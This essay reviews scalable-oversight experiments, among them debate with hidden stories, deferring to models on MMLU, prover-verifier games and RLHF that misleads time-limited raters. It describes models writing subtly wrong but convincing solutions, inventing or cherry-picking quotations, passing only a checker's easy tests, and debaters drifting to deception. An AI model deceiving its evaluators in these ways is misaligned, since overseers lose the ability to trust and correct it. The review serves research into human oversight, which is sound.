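A person and a model together can outperform either alone even if the person never evaluates anything the model writes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that this happened to some extent on MMLU. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that correct answers tended to follow shorter conversations, and that accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the assistant. They think participants may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

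A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the others, where it is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy will be:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 76%

The actual figure was 75.4%. The calculation generously assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. Still, the MMLU result doesn't require any skill at spotting the model's errors.

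The evidence from the transcripts is only suggestive, because easy questions produce both short conversations and correct answers. In a replication with a stronger model, Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. They did not find it on QuALITY in either dataset, and they argue that the strategy would have been useless there because nobody had time to read the story.

That argument seems too strong. Unaided participants got almost half of the QuALITY questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing, so they must have found or inferred some of the answers. If they copied the model's direct answers on the rest, the same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the real figure, and chance could explain much of the difference. The participants' notes about checking quotations are better evidence that they did more than defer to the model.

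### Questions on which people had little to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions had two options and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose them so that the model would answer 75% correctly.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Before these discussions, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, according to the extended version, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The instructions included techniques from the Anthropic experiment, such as asking for specific facts and clearing the conversation to cross-examine the assistant. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before they began.

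People who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Cross-examining the model therefore produced no better results than accepting its answers.

Cross-examination sometimes worked. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, the participant had caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had simply given the participant the right answer. But participants also rejected correct answers, and these mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

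In the main experiment, people had far more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, that might help them verify its answer.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. The list may have failed partly because its suggestions weren't very good. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

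Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" on a legal question. Confidence in wrong answers still rose among later participants, who were paid $15 for each correct answer.

Twenty minutes with a QuALITY story would have closed most of the gap for the Surge participants, but in surgery and contract law the same amount of time didn't raise people's scores above those of the model they were checking. A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this may be luck, but seeing the model's answer first may also have made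 good researchers worse.

### Why deferring fails with better models

Deferring adds accuracy only when people know things that the model doesn't. In the calculation for MMLU, the team's gain over the model is k(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy. With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points for the 2022 model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus alone scored 86.8% on MMLU, more than the 78.0% that four people and the 2022 model reached by voting. The same person would add fewer than six points to Claude 3 Opus's score, and probably far fewer, because a strong model's remaining errors are likely to be on questions that most people can't answer either.

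The person checks nothing on the other 57% of questions. If a model gave false answers only where its supervisor had no knowledge of the subject, a supervisor who deferred to it would approve all of them. Scalable oversight is meant to catch this kind of error.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind, in which people and an AI model each checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers then used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

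All of the improvement came from the 15% of sentences on which people still outperformed the AI. When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning, they made more mistakes whenever the verdict was wrong. Seeing only quotations and search results helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, much like the quotations from QuALITY stories. In a later round, people had become better at the task and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of combining people and AI as a moving target.

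Better models have made the QuALITY experiment outdated in the same way. In 2022, people who found the relevant passage could correct the assistant because they understood the passage better than it did. Today's strongest models understand these stories about as well as people with unlimited time. A participant with five minutes would now do best by accepting the model's answer almost every time, and would score above 90% without supervising the model.

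Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model. Reporting accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong would also help. In their preliminary experiment, reading both arguments made people more accurate on those questions, but this finding was exploratory, and overall scores did not improve significantly.

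## Replacing the time limit with hidden text and costs per round

In 2023, debate researchers at New York University stopped giving judges brief access to the story. Michael and colleagues let debaters read the whole text, but judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy.

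The change put judges at a disadvantage in information instead of time. Even with more time, these judges could not have learned what the debaters left out.

### Judges who never see the story

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with a background in Jewish legal reasoning.

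The judge begins by stating how likely each of the two answers is to be correct. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that they take turns, and between rounds the judge can ask questions, comment, or end the debate. A debater's turn has at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows they are unaltered. A consultant gets twice the space, so each round has the same amount of text as in a debate.

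The participants completed 413 sessions, some of them with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant.

| Session | Number | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Human debate's lead over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, chance would typically shift the difference by about five points. The comparison also wasn't fully randomised, because the consultancies began in June, four months after the debates. The difference remained barely significant when Michael and colleagues controlled for who was judging.

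Dishonest consultants did well by holding back evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and one of their tips was that a dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence for the other answer should say the story contained none. In a debate, the opponent would quote that evidence.

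GPT-4 did about equally well as a debater and as a consultant, which Michael and colleagues attribute to its weak arguing. Two GPT-4 debaters together quoted 127 characters of new material per round, compared with 362 for two people. Of the material GPT-4 debaters quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

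Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, about 970 characters or 170 words, which takes roughly 40 seconds to read. The readers in speed validation could get through about as much of a story, and most of them missed these questions. They had four options to choose from instead of two, but much of the difference is probably that they had to find the right passage themselves, whereas the judges saw passages chosen by debaters who had read the whole story.

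Michael and colleagues see the small share as promising for questions that draw on far more material than a judge could read. Repeating the experiment with stories of different lengths would show whether the share keeps shrinking as the material grows, as the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues would suggest.

### A price on each round

If a debate could go on forever, the debaters could quote the entire story and the judge's disadvantage would disappear. Michael and colleagues therefore charged the judge for every extra round:

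S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at the start scores 0. A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses 4.3 points. Judges get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

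Suppose that a judge is 80% sure of one answer and is well calibrated, meaning that such judgements turn out right 80% of the time. The judge's expected score, before any fees, is

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72

At 90% confidence, the same calculation gives −0.47. If the judge expects another round to leave them 90% sure of one answer or the other, the round raises their expected score by 0.25 points for a penalty of 0.05, so they should continue.

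Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 points per round so that a judge who is already 90% sure would still benefit from a round that adds only two percentage points. The penalty is harder on undecided judges, because going from 50% to 60% improves the expected score by just 0.03. That round would lose points on its own, although it might be worth taking as a step towards later ones. Quoting a whole story at 500 characters a round would take about 55 rounds and lose almost 2.8 points, while a judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one point, so the penalty keeps the story hidden in practice.

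By this measure, only human debate was worth the judge's time. Its judges averaged −0.89. Judges in the other three kinds of session averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have done better to answer 50% and end the session immediately. The penalties for each round account for only about 0.2 points of the loss, and most of the rest comes from confident wrong answers.

Even with a small penalty for each round, judges often stopped too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had decided after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. The percentages fit 24 wrong verdicts, so this is about six debates, and the figure would mean more alongside the share of correct verdicts that also came after one round. The penalty can't have been the only reason judges stopped early, because it affected their place on a leaderboard but not their hourly pay.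 Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged them.

Overconfidence probably contributed too. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. A judge who feels 99% sure expects to score −0.08, so even a round that removed all doubt would seem to gain only 0.03 after the per-round penalty. If such a judge is right 88% of the time, the true expected score is −0.81, and another round could be well worth the penalty. A per-round penalty leads judges to stop at a sensible point only if they know how uncertain they should be.

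### AI debaters and a cap on words

Better AI debaters reversed the disappointing result for GPT-4. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the story hidden but had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument, then used a second prompt to pick the most persuasive one. They chose 21 judges from 30 recruits, based on how well the recruits agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

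Judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. No judge could see the same story twice, so this baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. If careful readers could reach 92.5%, the ceiling Michael and colleagues estimated for their own questions, debate closed about 86% of the gap. With a ceiling of 100%, it closed 70%.

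Judges had no time limit and no per-round penalty. Khan and colleagues ran every session for three rounds, partly to avoid the early stopping seen in the previous study. They limited transcripts to 900 words, with 150 words for each debater's argument and 300 for each of a consultant's. The limits ensured that debates and consultancies contained the same amount of text and counteracted AI judges' tendency to prefer longer arguments; they weren't intended to save the judges time.

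Judges could comment and ask questions after each round in some sessions and read a finished transcript in others. Their accuracy after debates was identical in both formats. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards what is still unclear. In earlier pilots, Michael and colleagues found debates without judge interaction more confusing, because debaters tended to overestimate how clear their case was and ended the debate too early. A fixed number of rounds also solves that problem.

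The amount of reading also seems to have mattered little. In one trial, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Over three rounds, the shorter arguments take about two minutes to read and the longer ones about eight. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% in all their experiments with GPT-4 models, although the questions, models and prompts varied.

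AI judges were less accurate, and the best of them scored 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% unaided. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In follow-up work described in the same talk, researchers trained a better-calibrated judge, and its accuracy still rose as the debaters became stronger.

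### What changed besides the clock

The time limit alone may not explain why judges with 90 seconds gained nothing from arguments while judges with no limit gained a lot, because almost everything else changed too.

| | Single-turn study, 2022 | Two-turn study, 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Open for 90 seconds | Open for up to 5 minutes | Hidden | Hidden |
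| Debate compared with | Story alone; story with quotations | Story with quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters | AI models |
| Replies | None | One | Until the judge stops | Two further rounds |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes | In some sessions |
| Judges | Crowdworkers | Selected freelancers | Debaters who reviewed their mistakes together | Recruits selected after training |
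| Limit | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.05 points a round | 900 words |

A weaker baseline accounts for part of the reversal. In the single-turn study, judges with quotations and arguments scored 71%, four points more than judges with the story alone. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate added 28 points. Seven of the extra 24 points come from the baseline, since judges who can't see the story do worse alone than judges who can skim it. The other 17 come from higher accuracy after the debate.

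The choice of baseline matters even more when it includes quotations. Parrish and colleagues found that judges did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an AI judge, which was also most accurate with quotations alone, and less accurate with arguments alone than with both. If they had used quotations alone as their baseline, they might have reported another null result, at least for AI judges. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations when deciding.

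Stricter question selection probably explains some of the 17 points. Both later studies dropped every question on which the untimed readers disagreed, which raises the accuracy any judge can reach. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022, because their judges were at a greater disadvantage and their method of choosing questions differed slightly.

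They credit their success to debates of unlimited length, judges who could ask questions, and the hidden story. The later experiment weakens the case for the first two, because judges who read a finished transcript of three rounds did as well as those who took part. Rebuttal may not be essential either. With AI judges, Khan and colleagues got their best accuracy after one or two rounds, and the first round contains no replies. They used three rounds because that seemed the minimum for debaters to criticise each other and respond. Bowman described a similar experiment at Anthropic in which each AI debater made a single long argument, and the judge's accuracy still rose from 73% to 78% during training.

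The evidence for debater skill is stronger. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, human judges' accuracy after debates fell. They also found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates. Judge training may also have helped, since participants in the first hidden-text study got feedback after every session. However, neither study isolates the effect of training.

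The remaining difference is that the later judges took longer. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 judgements, which would be more than nine minutes each, whereas the median judge in the single-turn study took about one minute. At 250 words a minute, a 900-word transcript takes more than three and a half minutes to read, so a judge with 90 seconds couldn't have finished it.

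Judges therefore probably need enough time to read the debate, but there is little evidence that extra time beyond that produced the gain. The judges in 2022 had usually stopped before their limit, and those with five minutes gained no more from arguments than those with 90 seconds. Later judges did not clearly improve when they had three times as much to read. Most of the reversal can be explained by a weaker baseline, clearer questions, and debaters who were better at finding evidence for judges who had no other source. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown exactly how much each contributed. Researchers could test the effect of time directly by giving the transcripts from Khan and colleagues to new judges, some with two minutes and some with ten.

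### What each restriction takes from the judge

These experiments restrict the judge with a hard cut-off, a penalty per round, a word cap or a hidden text. The dispute about the alien ship in the two-turn study shows how these restrictions differ. One debater claims that the ship is delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, and the other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

A hard time limit restricts how long the judge has but lets the judge decide how to use that time. The judge can search the story for "bounty", find nothing and reject the claim within seconds. If the next claim requires reading three pages, time may run out before the judge finishes, however useful those pages would have been.

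With a cost per round, judges can take more time if they think it is worth the cost. The point at which each judge stops shows how much they expect to learn by continuing. But the experimenter loses control over the size of the gap, because a patient judge will see more of the story than an impatient one. The results also depend on how well judges assess their own uncertainty.

A word cap mainly restricts the debaters. The judge can reread the transcript without a time limit, but the honest debater may not have room to quote the text that shows what the ship's masters want. Caps can also protect the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which an AI judge rewards AI debaters. The training limits debaters to 150 words because they would otherwise probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of making better arguments. The paper calls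 for less restrictive measures in future, since a cap also limits what an honest critic can express.

Hiding the text prevents the judge from checking claims independently. If a debater invents bounty hunters, for example, the judge can't search the text for "bounty" and has to infer the invention from the debater's failure to quote a line about them. The judge also can't read what surrounds a quotation, so they depend on the other debater to object when it is misleading, and a consultancy has no other debater.

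Michael and colleagues argue that this setup is closer to judging systems far more knowledgeable than oneself. It does share one important feature with that situation, since the judge can't see what the expert knows and has to rely on what the expert chooses to reveal. But none of the restrictions makes the evidence itself hard to understand, because anyone who reads English can follow the right quotation once it is on the screen. Bowman said in 2023 that the next step was a harder set of questions, on which smart and careful judges would still need the debaters even with plenty of time and resources.

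Both studies hid the story from the judge and added other restrictions. Michael and colleagues added a penalty for each round and a character limit, while Khan and colleagues added a word limit and a fixed number of rounds. We can therefore learn little from their results about what any one restriction does by itself.

### Debates with partly hidden evidence since 2025

Later experiments have hidden evidence other than short stories from the judge. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the hidden evidence is an image. Two models that can see it disagree about the answer to a question, and a text-only model decides between them using their arguments and their descriptions of the image. The debaters have about 7 billion parameters and the judge has 32 billion, so the judge isn't weaker in general, but it can't see the image.

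On the questions where the models disagreed, the judge was right 59% to 61% of the time after debates and 47% to 60% of the time after consultancies, depending on the debater. For all four debaters, the judge was right more often after debates, by 13 percentage points for the least accurate debater and by less than one point for the most accurate.

This judge had even less reliable evidence than the judges of hidden stories, because a description of an image is not a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues had expected debate to fail without verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story. The image experiment doesn't test that danger, because each model defended only its own answer, so its mistakes were presumably honest.

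*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Two GPT-4o advisers received relevant reference sources and cited them to human judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical ones. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The seven-point gain from debate is much smaller than with hidden stories, perhaps because people already had opinions about COVID-19 but not about the stories.

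Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also used QuALITY, with AI judges who couldn't see the story. They tested debating instructions against each other over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often and generating variations on them. Instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. That run had only ten questions, and the figure includes instructions that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In another run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore weaken under stronger competition.

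Other recent experiments hide no text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, and has to work out whether the answer is correct. Carro and colleagues likewise gave their debaters no private text. They limited each turn to 100 words to hold the judges' attention. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%.

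That improvement is statistically significant, but the percentages suggest there were only 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. In the hidden-story experiments, judges reached 84% and 88%. The comparison is loose because the topics, debaters and judges all differ, but the higher accuracy is what one would expect if debate helps most when the honest side can settle the matter with a quotation. Carro and colleagues argue that experiments should not reduce the difference between debater and judge to a single factor such as privileged access to information. They chose AI judges that score lower than the debaters on general tests.

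## Time-limited people as checks on what training does to a model

In debate and sandwiching experiments, researchers limit people's time and test whether some form of help makes them more accurate. Researchers can also use a time limit to study what training does to a model. They give people a fixed time to mark the model's outputs as right or wrong, and compare people's accuracy on outputs from before and after training. If people are less accurate on the outputs from after training, training has made the outputs harder for a hurried person to judge.

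Two papers from 2024 used this method and got opposite results. One group trained a model to write mathematical solutions that people could check in 45 seconds. The other found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people who had three or ten minutes to check them.

### Future gaps and ordinary haste

A time limit in such a study can imitate a future gap in ability, where people supervise a system they can't follow. It can also imitate ordinary rating conditions, since people who rate outputs for AI companies are often in a hurry.

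Suppose people with three minutes to judge an answer approve more wrong answers after a model is trained. If a company gives its own raters three minutes, the finding applies to them directly, even if they would spot every error in an hour. The company can fix the problem by paying for more time. If the three minutes stand for a gap in ability between overseer and model, however, paying for more time would not fix the problem, and the finding carries over only if people who lack time fail in the same ways as people who lack ability.

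A time limit meant to imitate ordinary conditions should roughly match the time real raters get. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg found that people rating answers by Bard, an early Google chatbot, had as little as three minutes. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper interview with a later Google rater, whose time limit per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

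### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied legibility, their term for reasoning being clear and easy to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems.

A model was first rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to mark each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

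The proposed remedy is a game between two provers, which write solutions, and a verifier, which scores them. The helpful prover tries to get correct solutions accepted, and the sneaky prover tries to get wrong ones accepted. A single large model plays both provers, with a prompt assigning the role, and the verifier is a much smaller model.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against it. In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scores below the average for its batch gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the reward is its margin over the average if it fits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one), and minus that margin if it doesn't. A sneaky prover therefore gains most from a wrong solution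 that looks right to the verifier, and the verifier learns from such solutions in the next round.

The researchers want the game to end with a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. They proved that this outcome is equivalent to a kind of equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes provers with no limits on what they can write, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for real models.

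Training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, but became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the provers' solutions became hard to read.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One early solution, to a problem about how long a student spent on an exam, contains three arithmetic errors, including 45 + 90 = 110. A later one is for a problem about two flatmates who paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. It gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

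### Checking a solution in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The instructions told them that they might not have time to read everything and that this was "by design". A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 190 words in 45 seconds, but the published example has about 240 words, including the problem, plus a long chain of additions.

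Most adults could check a grade-school problem if they had time, so without a limit they would probably judge nearly all the solutions correctly, and a change in legibility would be hard to detect. Kirchner and colleagues want to help people evaluate superhuman models, so their time limit mainly stands in for a future gap between overseer and model.

People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were only as legible as those the model wrote before the game, but far more of them were correct. The paper shows the human accuracies in charts without exact values.

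For the sneaky prover, people's accuracy fell over the rounds, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them better at spotting errors in later rounds, which would hide a decline, but fatigue could have produced one. In the main study, the researchers randomised the assignment of solutions and capped each person's work at four hours to avoid both effects.

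A 45-second limit also makes it hard to distinguish a long solution from an obscure one. People would struggle to judge a clear 600-word solution in that time but could judge it well in five minutes. The model that the researchers trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions, so some of the drop in human accuracy may reflect length. Length can't explain the whole drop, because the model's solutions from late in training were also unintelligible. But length matters much less to someone who has plenty of time and can't follow the argument.

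The people and the verifier were also weak in different ways. Kirchner and colleagues contrast their design with the hidden-story debates because their provers differ from the verifier in capability instead of information. This is true of the small model, but the human checkers could do grade-school mathematics and lacked only time. The study is therefore evidence that solutions suited to a small model also suit a hurried adult, which surprised the researchers. It doesn't test whether such solutions suit an adult who could never solve the problem.

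Other research gives reasons to doubt that small models can generally stand in for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that its weak judge and the stronger model it supervises have similar architectures and training data, so a gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure.

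Training only for correctness still produced more correct answers than the game did. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this with a trained translator model. The rewritten solutions were easier to check and no less accurate, but the paper leaves precise measurement with human readers to future work.

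### Training a model to be convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF can teach a model to persuade its evaluators without making it better at the task. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small for the time, on questions from QuALITY and programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

For each story question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they first watched people check code and found that the checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, which imitates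 a hurried checker during training.

The 35 people who judged the story answers could see the whole story and had three minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Stories, reward based on judged arguments | Stories, general reward | Programming |
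|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rise in outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Rewarding the models for actual correctness misled people far less.

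In the first column, people did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. In the single-turn debate study, judges who had 90 seconds with the story and saw no arguments were wrong only about a third of the time. The questions and judges differed, but the trained model's arguments may well have been worse than no arguments.

The three-minute limit mainly imitates the time pressure that human judges ordinarily work under. The paper contrasts the judgements of experts with no time limit, which are too expensive for large-scale training, with those that developers actually collect from people with little time. It notes that users of rating websites may spend only about a minute. It also cites the debate studies as a precedent for three minutes, although those studies allowed 90 seconds or five minutes.

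Their participants were probably more careful than ordinary raters. For the story task, the researchers trained 45 people, dropped ten who did badly, and paid the rest $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. If untrained raters are easier to mislead, the effect could be larger in practice.

### Would longer checking have removed the effect?

These time limits constrained people much more than the limits in the debate studies did. The story judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers, who had 600 seconds, averaged 540 on the original model's programs and 558 on the trained model's.

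Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their data how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had more time. They describe the limit as decent but not excessive, and recommend repeating the work with more and less capable evaluators. They expect the findings to extend to other tasks because human judgement has general weaknesses.

Enough time would probably remove much of the effect on the stories, since the answer key comes from readers without a time limit. But those readers weren't shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in wrong AI answers after 20 minutes of research.

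How much the extra minutes would help also depends on the kind of error. The trained model sometimes invented evidence, and a suspicious reader can expose an invented quotation with a quick search. It also chose genuine but misleading quotations, which a reader can detect only by reading more of the story.

With programs, people would need to use the extra time differently. One wrong program passed all four tests that a participant wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. It would have passed four tests chosen at random from the benchmark about 0.5% of the time, so the participant's tests were evidently unusually easy for it. Four more tests of the same kind would probably not have exposed the program, but one with large or unusual inputs might have.

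The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so people relied more on tests, which the model had learned to pass. More time to read the code might help, especially for experienced programmers.

### Problems with the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the story experiment. They found that the training setup had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to choose an answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it couldn't check answers against it. Since the model in training could also rarely work out the right answer, persuasion was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

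The researchers reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They report that reward hacking disappeared even in this last test. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. This definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what the original study reported. They also did not repeat the human experiment, so they can't say how convincing people would have found the new models.

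According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the reward model's lack of access to the story as realistic, because human evaluators also have limited information. But hurried raters are a poor comparison. A rater with three minutes can search the story for a quotation, while a reward model without the story is like a rater who gets no time with the text and can't check anything.

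The critique mainly undermines the claim that standard RLHF produced the effect, not the measurement of the human judges. People who had three minutes with the story open accepted about two thirds of the model's wrong answers. The model had mostly trained on fragments too short to answer from, but this is a substantial failure of hurried checking whatever caused the model to write arguments that persuaded them. The programming result is also less certain than it first appeared, because the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

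Later work supports the general concern without relying on this code. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses to a set of shopping questions that received a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. It also increased all four forms of misleading language that the researchers measured in those responses.

Giving people more time to check would not solve the problem in every setting. *RLHS* (2025) describes a study where people used a chatbot while deciding whether to buy a product. They rated the chatbot immediately, and again after receiving more information about the outcome. Satisfaction with the RLHF model fell sharply in the second rating. The buyers had lacked information at first, and spending longer on the same conversation would not necessarily have told them whether the product met their needs.

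### Twenty minutes for a critique of a critique

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025, with a different Wen as first author) used a much longer limit in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique already identifies the important steps.

In their procedure, two people first answer a question and explain their reasoning. Someone else reads both answers and writes a critique with a verdict. Another person then reads the original answers and two such critiques, and decides which answer is correct. The judge at each stage can reject everything written so far, whereas a debate judge has to choose a side.

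The researchers limited people to 20 minutes per question at every stage to keep the work efficient. They enforced the limit through deadlines for whole packages of questions, so people could spend more time on some questions than others. They also recorded how long each judgement took. Thirty-two people, most of them experienced data annotators, worked on 64 questions for each task.

| Task | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among five answers | Average minutes, answering → judging critiques |
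|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 18.4 → 15.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 14.6 → 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 17.8 → 10.3 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 16.7 → 15.0 |
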